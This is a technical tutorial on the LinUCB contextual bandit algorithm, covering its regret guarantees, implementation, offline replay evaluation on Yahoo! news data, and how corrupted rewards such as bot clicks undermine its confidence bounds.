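# LinUCB for linear contextual bandits: regret guarantees and what corrupted rewards do to them

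## The decision problem, the linear reward model and regret

LinUCB is an algorithm for making repeated choices while learning which actions earn high rewards. In each round, it has several actions to choose from, a list of numbers describing each one, and a record of the rewards from earlier choices. It fits a linear formula to that record and picks the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. Researchers developed it for tasks such as choosing news articles and advertisements on web pages. Its average loss per round is proven to shrink towards zero if the recorded rewards are accurate apart from random noise. But bots click on advertisements, competitors write fake reviews, and sensors break, and the algorithm then learns from rewards that differ from what its choices were worth.

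### Choosing an article for a visitor

LinUCB addresses the contextual bandit problem. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the basic problem, a gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and can find the best one only by playing. In the contextual version, the gambler also receives some information before each play.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, studied the front page of Yahoo!, which highlighted one article for each visitor from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Each visit is a round, and the action is showing an article. Before choosing one, the algorithm, called the learner, has some features of the visitor and of every article in the pool. It encodes them as one vector x of d numbers per article, called that article's context or action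 vector. In the simpler of the two Yahoo! models, d was 6, with five numbers for how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and a constant. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is the probability of a click.

After the visit, the learner records whether the visitor clicked on the article shown, but it never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. This missing feedback distinguishes a bandit problem from ordinary prediction, and it means the learner must choose in each round between exploiting and exploring. It exploits by showing the article with the best estimate so far, and explores by showing one with a poor or uncertain estimate to improve that estimate. A learner that only exploits may settle on a mediocre article because the first few visitors shown a better one happened not to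 click. One that explores too much wastes visits on articles it already has good reason to think visitors are unlikely to click.

The Yahoo! data give an idea of how many clicks an algorithm can lose while learning. Li and colleagues compared two algorithms that ignored all features, one that explored at random and one that used the uncertainty of each estimate to guide exploration. On traffic where the algorithms only exploited what they had learned, both got about 1.6 times as many clicks per visit as choosing articles at random. On the traffic used for learning, random exploration got 1.33 times the random rate and guided exploration got 1.57 times. The two therefore learned about equally well, but random exploration lost many more clicks in the process. LinUCB also uses uncertainty to guide its exploration.

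### The linear reward model

To learn about an article from visitors who are all different, the learner needs some assumption that connects one round to another. LinUCB assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights that nobody knows in advance but that stay fixed:

r = x·θ* + η

Here r is the reward, θ* is the true parameter (a vector of d weights), x·θ* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and η is noise. A learner that knew θ* would do best by choosing the action with the largest x·θ* in each round. The problem is hard because the learner has to estimate θ* from the rewards that its earlier choices produced.

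The theory needs two further assumptions. The first limits the length of the vectors, since otherwise one bad round could add more regret than all the others combined. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) assume that every action vector and θ* have length at most 1. Every expected reward then lies between −1 and 1, so the regret from a single round is at most 2.

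The second assumption concerns the noise. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require it to be conditionally R-sub-Gaussian, which means that for every real number γ

E[exp(γη) | the past and the current action] ≤ exp(γ²R²/2).

In words, the noise averages zero whatever has happened so far and whichever action the learner picks, and large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Zero-mean normal noise with variance at most R² qualifies, as does any zero-mean noise confined to an interval of length 2R. For clicks with probability p, the noise is 1 − p when the visitor clicks and −p otherwise, so it lies in an interval of length 1 and R = 1/2 suffices. Corrupted rewards can violate the condition for every value of R. For example, if someone adds false clicks to one chosen article, the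 errors no longer average zero.

The linear reward model is an assumption, and often a rough one. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, point out that it fails to capture click rates in many recommendation systems, and that a learner with the wrong reward model can keep losing a fixed amount per round forever.

### One parameter for all actions, or one for each

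There are two common versions of the model. In one, all articles share a single parameter θ* and differ only in their vectors. Chu and colleagues analyse this version, as do most later theoretical papers. In the other, which Li and colleagues call the disjoint model, each article a has its own parameter θ*ₐ, and the learner runs a separate regression for each article. Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which all articles share some weights and each has others of its own.

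With separate parameters, a click on a football story changes the estimate for that story only, whereas with a common parameter it changes the estimates for every article with similar features. Sharing information between articles helps when data are scarce. With only 1% of the Yahoo! data, the hybrid version of LinUCB reached 1.48 times the random click rate, against 1.38 for the disjoint version. With all of the data, the disjoint version did better, at 1.80 against 1.73, presumably because each article then had enough visitors of its own that data from other articles were no longer needed.

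A corrupted reward, like an accurate one, affects only one article's estimate if each article has its own parameters, but it also affects the estimates for related articles if they share parameters. The damage that a given amount of corruption can do therefore depends on whether the parameters are shared.

It is enough to analyze the common-parameter version, because it includes the version with separate parameters as a special case. To represent an article, we use a vector of length d × K, where K is the number of articles, with a block of d positions for each one. We put the visitor's features in that article's block and fill the rest with zeros. A single parameter vector of the same length then holds all K separate parameters. This raises the dimension from d to dK, and the guarantees weaken as the dimension grows.

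### Regret

The standard measure of a learner's performance is regret, the total expected reward that it loses by not choosing the best available action in every round. Over T rounds, with xₜ for the vector of the action chosen in round t,

R(T) = Σₜ ( max x·θ* − xₜ·θ* ),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in round t. Suppose three articles have click probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 for the current visitor. Showing the second adds 0.01 to the regret, whether or not this particular visitor clicks. The next visitor may have different tastes and a different best article, and the comparison moves with them. Regret therefore measures the learner against someone who knows θ* and personalises perfectly, which is a harder standard than the best single article for everyone.

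Definitions of regret vary slightly. Chu and colleagues subtract the rewards actually drawn, including noise. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues leave the noise out, as the formula above does, and note that the result has the same expected value and varies less. Their quantity is strictly called pseudo-regret, but they and most other researchers call it regret.

Bandit algorithms are judged by how fast their regret grows with the number of rounds, T. A learner that picks at random loses about the same amount in every round, so its regret is proportional to T. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that R(T)/T goes to zero. For example, if regret is 5√T, the total is 500 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round, and 5,000 after a million rounds, or 0.005 per round. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues treat sublinear regret as the bare minimum to ask of an algorithm.

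If the expected reward of every suboptimal action is at least a fixed amount Δ > 0 below that of the best action, a learner with regret R(T) makes at most R(T)/Δ suboptimal choices in T rounds. When regret is sublinear, the fraction of rounds with a suboptimal choice therefore goes to zero as T grows. The learner need not estimate all of θ* accurately, because weights that never affect which action is best can stay uncertain without adding to regret.

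### Ridge regression and the shape of uncertainty

LinUCB estimates θ* by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. After some number of rounds the estimate θ̂ is the vector θ that makes

Σₛ (rₛ − xₛ·θ)² + λ‖θ‖²

as small as possible, where s runs over past rounds and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ rₛxₛ, with V = λI + Σₛ xₛxₛᵀ.

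The d-by-d matrix V is the design matrix. It starts as λ times the identity matrix I, which guarantees that V has an inverse before any data arrive, and each chosen action adds a term to it. V measures how much evidence the learner has in each direction of feature space, and its formula does not include the rewards.

LinUCB relies on the quantity √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which measures how uncertain the estimated reward of action x still is. Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the learner has chosen the action (1, 0) 99 times and the action (0, 1) three times. Then V is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so the quantity is 1/√100 = 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1/√4 = 0.5 for (0, 1). For (0.6, 0.8), an action the learner has never tried, it is about 0.40, close to the value for (0, 1) because the action points more in that poorly explored direction. Li and colleagues note that if one treats θ* as random, with a normal distribution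 with mean θ̂ and covariance V⁻¹, then √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is the standard deviation of the predicted reward.

It helps to picture the set of parameters that remain plausible. This is the set of all θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β,

an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. The number β, the confidence width, sets its overall size. In the example the ellipsoid reaches β/10 from its centre along the first axis and β/2 along the second, so it is a narrow ellipse, thin in the direction with 99 observations and long in the direction with three. Further choices of an action squeeze the ellipse along that action's direction. For any parameter inside it, the predicted reward of x differs from x·θ̂ by at most β√(xᵀV⁻¹x). LinUCB adds exactly this amount, the exploration bonus, to each action's estimated reward before it compares them. If β is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain θ*, no action's true expected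 reward can exceed its score.

### Where the method came from

Abe and colleagues introduced the linear version of the problem. *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) showed that confidence bounds could reduce the regret from order T^(3/4) to order √T. *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008) treated the actions as vectors from a fixed, possibly infinite set. Li and colleagues named LinUCB in 2010 and replaced the eigenvalue computations in Auer's algorithm with ridge regression. In tests on more than 33 million Yahoo! events, LinUCB earned up to 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm without features when all the data were available. Its regret is harder to bound because its choices depend on past rewards, so the data behind each estimate are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list Li's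 paper among several that overlooked this. Chu and colleagues avoided the difficulty by proving their bound for a modified algorithm that keeps the relevant rewards independent. In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues constructed a confidence ellipsoid that remains valid however the learner picks its actions. They named their algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit algorithm". When all actions share one parameter, OFUL is the algorithm that most current theory calls LinUCB.

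### True and observed rewards

All of this work assumes that a recorded reward differs from the action's real worth only by zero-mean noise. To drop the assumption, add one term:

rₜ = xₜ·θ* + ηₜ + cₜ

The true reward xₜ·θ* is the action's actual value, and the observed reward rₜ is the number the learner receives. The corruption cₜ is the amount by which the observed reward was altered, and the corruption total C is the sum of its absolute values over all rounds. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced an early version of this setup for bandits without features. In each round, an adversary who knows the learner's past choices sees the randomly drawn rewards and replaces them. The learner then receives the replacement for the action it picked. The adversary in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) is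 stronger because it also sees the current action before choosing the corruption.

Corrupted rewards can hide a learner's regret. In one example, article A has a true click probability of 0.05 and article B has one of 0.03, but bots click on B often enough to raise its recorded rate to 0.08. A learner that shows B to 100,000 visitors records about 8,000 clicks, and its regret computed from the observed rewards is zero because B has the higher recorded rate. Only about 3,000 of those clicks came from readers. Showing A would have brought 5,000, so the true regret is 2,000 and grows by 0.02 with each additional visitor.

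Regret can be measured on the observed rewards or on the genuine ones, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) considers both. Using observed rewards makes sense when the operator actually receives the altered reward. With click fraud and fake reviews, the aim is to do well on the genuine rewards, so regret should be measured on those. Genuine rewards are also the better choice when the corruption comes from accidental faults, because the corrupted rewards in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (2022) may have no finite average, and a regret defined by their averages would be meaningless.

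*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that regret in true rewards and regret in observed rewards differ by at most 2C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any action's reward. If C is well below √T, this difference is small compared with the regret a learner would have anyway. If C grows in proportion to T, as it does with the bots, a learner can have observed regret of order √T, which looks like success, but true regret of order T. Regret here therefore always means regret in true rewards. An operator cannot compute it from the log alone, because that requires knowing θ*.

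The exploration bonus does not reflect corrupted rewards either, because V depends on how often the learner chose an action and not on whether the rewards were genuine. If each article has its own parameter and a single constant feature, with λ = 1, then √(xᵀV⁻¹x) for article B is about 0.0032 after B has been shown 100,000 times. The learner's interval for B is then 0.08 ± 0.0032β, which excludes the true value of 0.03 unless β is at least about 16.

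## Running LinUCB step by step

From past rounds, LinUCB needs to keep only the design matrix V and a vector b, the sum of the chosen action vectors, each multiplied by its observed reward. For a given λ and β, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before the first round, set V = λI and b = 0.
2. Compute the estimate θ̂ = V⁻¹b.
3. Give each available action x the score x·θ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).
4. Choose the action with the highest score, breaking ties in any way.
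5. Observe the reward r of the chosen action x. Add xxᵀ to V and rx to b, then go back to step 2 for the next round.

This version uses one parameter vector for all actions, and Chu and colleagues present it with λ = 1. Because b holds only totals, an operator who later discovers that some rewards were false needs a separate log of the rounds to subtract them.

### An example with two actions

Suppose two actions, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), are available in every round, and θ* = (0.5, 0.6). The true reward of A is 0.5 and that of B is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78, so each choice of A adds 0.28 to the regret. Let λ = 1 and β = 1, and assume the rewards have no noise.

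In round 1, θ̂ is zero and both vectors have length 1, so both scores equal 1. We break the tie in favour of A and observe a reward of 0.5. V now has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, b is (0.5, 0), and θ̂ is (0.25, 0). A's estimated reward is half the observed reward because, with λ = 1, the penalty has the same weight as one observation of zero.

In round 2, A scores 0.25 + √0.5 = 0.957 and B scores 0.15 + √0.82 = 1.056. LinUCB chooses B because its larger exploration bonus outweighs its lower estimate. The reward of 0.78 changes b to (0.968, 0.624) and V to the matrix with rows (2.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), which gives θ̂ = (0.354, 0.277).

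In round 3, both bonuses happen to be 0.671, so the estimates decide. They are 0.354 for A and 0.434 for B, for scores of 1.025 and 1.105, and LinUCB chooses B again. The next rounds go like this:

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | A |
| 2 | 0.957 | 1.056 | B |
| 3 | 1.025 | 1.105 | B |
| 4 | 1.050 | 1.099 | B |
| 5 | 1.063 | 1.085 | B |
| 6 | 1.072 | 1.071 | A |
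| 7 | 0.990 | 1.070 | B |

A's score rises between rounds 2 and 6 although LinUCB does not choose it. The two actions share the first feature, so the high rewards from B also raise the estimate for A. B's bonus falls from 0.906 to 0.438, while A's falls only from 0.707 to 0.645. By round 6, A's score is slightly higher than B's, so LinUCB chooses A again, which brings its score back down.

If the run continues, LinUCB chooses A 11 times in all, the last time after about 10,000 rounds. After that, A's score stays below 0.78 and B's stays above it, so the total regret stays at 11 × 0.28 = 3.08. With noisy rewards, the theoretical β grows slowly, and LinUCB would keep returning to A at longer and longer intervals.

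### Updating the inverse

Steps 2 and 3 use V only through its inverse. Inverting a d-by-d matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, but each round changes V only by adding xxᵀ. For such a change, called a rank-one update, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

(V + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = V⁻¹ − (V⁻¹x)(V⁻¹x)ᵀ / (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

Computing V⁻¹x takes d² multiplications, and forming and subtracting the matrix on the right takes a small multiple of d² more operations. The update therefore takes order d² operations per round, and scoring takes order d² more for each available action.

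In round 2 of the example, V⁻¹ has 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal, so V⁻¹x for action B is (0.3, 0.8) and the denominator is 1.82. The top-left entry of the inverse becomes 0.5 − 0.09/1.82 = 0.451, and its square root, 0.671, is A's bonus in round 3.

By the same formula, if xᵀV⁻¹x equals q before LinUCB chooses x, it equals q/(1 + q) after one choice and q/(1 + nq) after n choices in a row. The bonus of an action that LinUCB keeps choosing therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

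To reduce computation, Li and colleagues (2010) suggested a different method, updating V in every round but recomputing its inverse only periodically. Angioli, Barbirotta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Implementation of LinearUCB through Algorithmic Improvements and Vector Computing Acceleration*, point out that this makes the model slower to take in new data, uses more memory, and still requires periodic full inversions. They use Sherman–Morrison instead, to run LinUCB on small devices with little memory and power.

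With thousands of features, even d² is too much, especially if every action has its own matrix. *Scalable LinUCB* (Shustova, Samsonov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on Amazon product data in which exact LinUCB ran with 2,500 features but not with 4,900, where a single matrix has 24 million entries. Their variant approximates the inverse by a diagonal matrix plus a correction built from r directions, which reduces memory and computation to order dr. Its recommendations were as good as exact LinUCB's at the sizes where both ran, and it still worked with 16,900 features. The usual regret guarantee carries over if r directions are enough to represent the correction exactly. Shustova and colleagues know of no guarantee otherwise.

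### Choosing λ and the confidence width

Setting λ = 1 has the same effect on the estimate as starting with one observation of zero reward along each feature axis. A larger λ keeps estimates close to zero for longer. It also reduces early exploration if β stays the same, because an action's bonus before any data is β/√λ times the length of its vector. The theoretical value of β offsets this by including the term S√λ, where S is a user-supplied upper bound on the length of θ*. The initial ellipsoid then extends at least S from zero in every direction, so it contains θ*. In the example, θ* is shorter than 1 and there is no noise, so β = 1 is large enough in every round.

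Li and colleagues set λ = 1 and derived a width of 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the accepted probability of error. This is about 2.4 for δ = 0.05, but it is valid only for independent observations, which LinUCB does not produce. A width valid for LinUCB is larger. The formula in Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2022), *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, gives about 6 for a regression with six features, a million clicks or non-clicks, and the same δ.

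In practice, people often tune β on recorded data. When Li and colleagues did this, the click rate during learning first rose and then fell as β increased. With a small β, the algorithms failed to find good articles, and with a large one, they kept showing poor articles to learn more about them. They note that even the smaller value of 2.4 can be larger than necessary. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tightened the theory and report that their smaller confidence sets performed vastly better in experiments. Tuning β below the theoretical value may get more clicks, but the proof of the regret bound no longer applies.

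A simpler choice is whether to add a constant feature equal to 1, as the Yahoo! team did. Without it, the model predicts a reward of zero whenever all features are zero. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, a 2026 paper that still uses LinUCB with separate parameters as its base method, also adds a constant feature.

### Running the disjoint and hybrid models

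In the disjoint model, where each article has its own parameters, LinUCB keeps a separate V and b for every article. Step 5 updates only the pair for the article shown. A new article starts with V = λI and b = 0, which gives it a large bonus. Editors can remove an old article without affecting the rest.

LinUCB would make the same choices with one long stacked vector, because the large design matrix would then consist of separate blocks with zeros everywhere else. Keeping the blocks apart takes much less memory and computation. For 20 articles with six features each, the separate matrices have 20 × 36 = 720 entries in total, while the large one has 120 × 120 = 14,400.

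The hybrid model adds shared weights w*, so the expected reward of article a is

z·w* + x·θ*ₐ

where z describes the combination of visitor and article. At Yahoo!, z had 36 entries, the products of six visitor features with six article features. Li and colleagues keep one matrix for the shared weights and a few small ones for each article.

Inverting the shared matrix takes most of the computation. In an example from Angioli and colleagues with 8 visitor features and 16 article features, it takes about 2.1 million operations, compared with 512 for one article's matrix. They avoid the inversion by using the Woodbury formula, which extends Sherman–Morrison to several added terms at once.

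Das and Sinha (2024), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Hybrid Payoff*, instead stack the shared and separate weights into one vector, so that ordinary LinUCB applies. The stacked vector is long but mostly zeros for any one action. They use this sparsity to justify a smaller exploration bonus in their variant, HyLinUCB. In their experiments, separate regressions had the lowest regret when article-specific weights far outnumbered shared ones. HyLinUCB did best in all other cases, including on Yahoo! data.

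### Testing on recorded visits

To compare algorithms on a live website, a company has to show real visitors the choices of each one, including the bad ones. A log of past visits is safer but incomplete, because it contains the reward only for the article that the visitor saw. Li and colleagues solved this with a method now known as replay evaluation. Yahoo! had shown some of its visitors articles picked at random, and the method goes through the log of those visits in order:

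1. Give the algorithm the features of the next logged visitor and of the available articles, and let it choose.
2. If it chooses the article that the visitor actually saw, reveal the logged reward, count it, and let the algorithm learn from it.
3. If it chooses a different article, skip the visit. The algorithm learns nothing from it.

The average of the counted rewards estimates the average reward the algorithm would have received on live traffic. The estimate is unbiased if the visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the logging policy chose each of the K articles with equal probability. The algorithm's choice then matches the logged article with probability 1/K, whatever the visitor's features and whatever the algorithm has learned so far. The counted visits are therefore a random sample with the same distribution as live traffic. By induction over the rounds, every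 possible history is as likely in replay as it would be live.

Replay can give a biased estimate if the log didn't choose articles with equal probability. Suppose half of all visitors are sports fans who click on a sports story with probability 0.10, and the rest click on it with probability 0.02. An algorithm that shows everyone this story gets an average of 0.06 clicks per visit. But if the log comes from a system that showed the story to 90% of fans and 10% of the others, fans make up 90% of the matching visits, and the replay estimate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092. If the log picked articles at random with unequal but known probabilities, the evaluator can correct for them by discarding more visits.

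Replay uses only about one visit in K, so a test of T rounds needs about KT logged visits. The proof also assumes an unlimited log. With a finite log, the number of matches is random and the average may be slightly biased. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) shows that the error for a fixed policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the length of the log.

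This guarantee does not extend to every learning algorithm. Suppose visitors always click on one article and never on another, and an algorithm picks one of the two based on the first visitor and then sticks with it. If each article is equally likely to be picked, the algorithm's expected reward is 0.5 per visit, but any single run gives an average of either 0 or 1, however long the log. LinUCB's click rate varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the mean over 100 replays, each on a random half of a log of more than four million visits.

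Real visits also break the assumptions, since articles come and go and the same people return, so the 2011 study compared replay with live traffic. For a fixed serving policy, the replay and live click rates were very close on each of ten days. The study also compared them for three learning algorithms. Editorial rules missing from the log changed the live click rates, but by similar factors for all three, so replay still ranked the algorithms reliably. Unlike LinUCB, all three explored at random, so this comparison did not test LinUCB on live traffic.

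Replay estimates the observed reward, so if bots clicked on an article while Yahoo! was recording the log, any algorithm that shows that article gets credit for the false clicks.

### What LinUCB gained at Yahoo!

For the 2010 experiment, Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009, then ran it once on about 36 million visits from 3 to 9 May. They started with 1,193 features per visitor, covering age, gender, location and past behaviour on Yahoo! sites. They used older data to group similar visitors into five clusters, and the disjoint model's six features are based on those clusters.

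The main baseline was ε-greedy, which shows a random article with probability ε and otherwise the one with the highest estimated click rate. UCB adds a bonus to each article's estimate, which shrinks the more often the article has been shown. Both were tested without features and in a version that ran separately in each of the five clusters. Another ε-greedy algorithm used the same disjoint linear model as LinUCB. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles, on traffic where the algorithms only exploited what they had learned. In the columns for 10% and 1%, the algorithms could learn from only that share of the data.

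| Algorithm | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.465 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.541 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, disjoint model | 1.769 | 1.529 | 1.262 |
| UCB in each cluster | 1.781 | 1.636 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, disjoint model | 1.795 | 1.655 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid model | 1.730 | 1.675 | 1.482 |

With all the data, LinUCB's 12.5% lead over plain ε-greedy comes mostly from using features. A policy given every article's overall click rate in advance, but no information about the visitor, reached only 1.615. The ε-greedy algorithm with the disjoint model got most of LinUCB's gain, at 1.769. But on the traffic used for learning, it reached only 1.309, compared with 1.647 for LinUCB. Both used the same features and linear model, so this difference of about 26% comes from how they explored.

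The linear model added little here. Running UCB separately in each cluster came within 1% of disjoint LinUCB with all the data, and was slightly ahead with 1% of the data. Li and colleagues attribute this to the six features, which indicated little more than a visitor's cluster because about 85% of visitors matched one cluster more closely than the other four combined. They expected a larger difference between the two methods with more varied features.

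The hybrid model outperformed the disjoint one only when data were scarce. It was ahead with 10% of the data or less but slightly behind with 20%, at 1.708 against 1.714. With 1%, it earned 20% more clicks than plain ε-greedy. Each number comes from a single run, so small differences deserve caution. For example, ε-greedy in each cluster did worse on learning traffic with 20% of the data than with 10%, at 1.119 against 1.284, and the extra data is unlikely to be the reason.

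## Setting the confidence width and proving the regret bound

If the only errors in the rewards are zero-mean noise, LinUCB's regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T log T, with a probability the operator can choose. The proof below follows Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári's 2011 analysis of OFUL. It assumes that action vectors have length at most 1, that θ* has length at most S, that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, and that λ is at least 1. All logarithms are natural.

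### Finding a width that contains θ*

Let z be the sum of the past action vectors, each multiplied by the noise in its reward. Substituting the linear model into the ridge formula gives the error of the estimate:

θ̂ − θ* = V⁻¹z − λV⁻¹θ*

The first term comes from noise and the second from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero. If we measure the error the way the ellipsoid does, as √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ*)), it is at most

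√(zᵀV⁻¹z) + √λ S.

So β has to be at least this large in every round, and the first term is the hard one to bound. If all the actions were fixed in advance, that term, √(zᵀV⁻¹z), would be around R√d. But LinUCB picks its actions in response to earlier noise. For example, a lucky click on an article makes LinUCB more likely to show similar articles. The vectors in V therefore depend on the noise in z, so standard regression theory does not apply.

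A betting argument gets around this. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and picks a fixed vector u. In each round, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

exp( (u·x)η/R − (u·x)²/2 ),

where x is the action LinUCB chose and η is the noise. The sub-Gaussian condition, with γ = (u·x)/R, means that this factor has an expected value of at most 1, whatever happened before and whichever action LinUCB picked. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1.

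If the noise happened to pile up in one direction, a gambler who had picked u in that direction would now be rich. Nobody knows the direction beforehand, so the gambler spreads the initial wealth over all vectors u, in proportion to a normal density with mean zero and covariance I/λ. The total wealth is then an integral with an exact solution:

(det(λI) / det V)^(1/2) · exp( zᵀV⁻¹z / (2R²) )

A gambler with these odds has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching a wealth of 1/δ. Otherwise, stopping at that moment would give an expected wealth above 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

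zᵀV⁻¹z ≤ R² ( 2 log(1/δ) + log(det V / det(λI)) ).

This bound is called self-normalised because it measures z with a matrix V built from the same data. Spreading the bet over all u is known as the method of mixtures, which *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) traces to 1970 work on Brownian motion.

It remains to bound the determinant, which is the product of V's eigenvalues. Their sum is dλ plus the squared lengths of the chosen vectors, so it is at most dλ + T. For a given sum, the product is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, and hence det V is at most (λ + T/d)^d. This gives the confidence width:

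β = R√( 2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + T/(dλ)) ) + √λ S

With R = S = λ = 1, δ = 0.01, d = 10 and T = 100,000, the two terms under the root are 9.2 and 92.1, and β is 11.1. Most of β comes from the dimension term. Raising the confidence level by reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases β only to 11.5. For the earlier example of a million clicks or non-clicks with six features, the formula gives 5.4. The slightly larger value of 6 quoted there comes from a looser version that puts δ inside the logarithm multiplied by d.

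Earlier theory needed far larger widths. The bound of Dani, Hayes and Kakade, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues restate it, gives about 638 in the ten-feature example. More recent gains are much smaller. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl, 2026) uses least squares restricted to a known set of possible parameters. Its width puts the S² term under the same root as the other terms, which would reduce the width in the example from 11.1 to 10.1.

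The operator has to supply R and S, and the guarantee fails if either is too small. For unknown S, *Spectral Bandits for Smooth Graph Functions* (Valko, Munos and colleagues, 2014) suggests replacing the corresponding term with one that grows slowly, such as log T. The regret bound then holds only once this term is large enough.

### An optimistic choice loses at most twice its bonus

Suppose that θ* is inside the ellipsoid. Let x be the action LinUCB chooses and x° the best available one. Then

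x°·θ* ≤ x°·θ̂ + β√(x°ᵀV⁻¹x°) ≤ x·θ̂ + β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) ≤ x·θ* + 2β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Suppose θ* is in the ellipsoid. Then no action's true reward exceeds its score, so the best action's true reward is at most its score. That score is at most the score of x, the action LinUCB chose, because LinUCB chooses the action with the highest score. The score of x is its estimated reward plus a bonus of β√(xᵀV⁻¹x), and its estimated reward exceeds its true reward by at most the same bonus. The regret of the round is therefore at most 2β√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

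LinUCB can therefore incur large regret in a round only if its reward estimate for the chosen action was very uncertain, and choosing the action reduces that uncertainty. The best action's bonus does not appear in the final expression, so the estimate for the best action can be very uncertain as long as that action's score is not too low.

Corrupted rewards break this step. The first and third inequalities both require θ* to be inside the ellipsoid, and corruption adds an error to the estimate that β does not account for. If θ* is outside, the best action's score can be lower than its true reward. LinUCB may then keep choosing a worse action whose bonus is already tiny, so a small bonus no longer implies a small loss. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that proofs for several related algorithms, in problems with a fixed finite set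 of actions, also use probability only to establish a single statement about the accuracy of the estimates. In LinUCB's case, the rest of the proof concerns only V, so it holds whether or not the rewards are corrupted.

### The bonuses cannot stay large

Write q for xᵀV⁻¹x, the squared bonus without the factor β². When LinUCB adds xxᵀ to the design matrix, the determinant grows by a factor of exactly 1 + q:

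det(V + xxᵀ) = det V · (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

In the previous section's two-action example, q was 1, 0.82 and 0.45 in the first three rounds, and the determinant rose from 1 to 2, then to 3.64 and 5.28. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to βᵈ/√det V, so for a fixed β, the ellipsoid shrinks a lot after an uncertain choice and hardly at all after a familiar one.

After T rounds, the product of all the factors 1 + q equals det V / det(λI), which is at most (1 + T/(dλ))^d. Since λ is at least 1 and the vectors have length at most 1, q is never above 1, and for such values q ≤ 2 log(1 + q). Taking logarithms of the product gives the elliptical potential lemma:

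Σ xₜᵀV⁻¹xₜ ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)),

where each term uses V as it was before that round's choice. With d = 10 and T = 100,000 the right-hand side is 184. It follows that √q can be 0.5 or more in at most 737 of the 100,000 rounds, however the available actions change.

The limit on the determinant can also save computation. In the same example, det V can double at most 132 times. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this limit in a variant of OFUL that recomputes its optimistic parameter only when det V has grown by a factor of 1 + c since the last time, where the operator chooses the constant c. The main term of the variant's regret bound is larger by a factor of √(1 + c). In their two-dimensional experiment, the variant had similar regret to OFUL with about 1/350 of the computation.

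### The regret bound in numbers

Adding up the rounds gives R(T) ≤ 2β Σ√q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, so

R(T) ≤ 2β √( 2dT log(1 + T/(dλ)) ).

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to constants, β and the second factor both contain √(d log T), so the bound is of order d√T log T. The published theorem has a slightly larger constant, 4 instead of 2√2, because one step in its proof is looser than necessary.

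The table shows the bound for R = S = λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10.

| Rounds T | Width β | Regret bound | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 23,000 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.1 | 95,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 370,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 13.1 | 1.4 million | 0.14 |
| 100,000,000 | 14.1 | 5.0 million | 0.05 |

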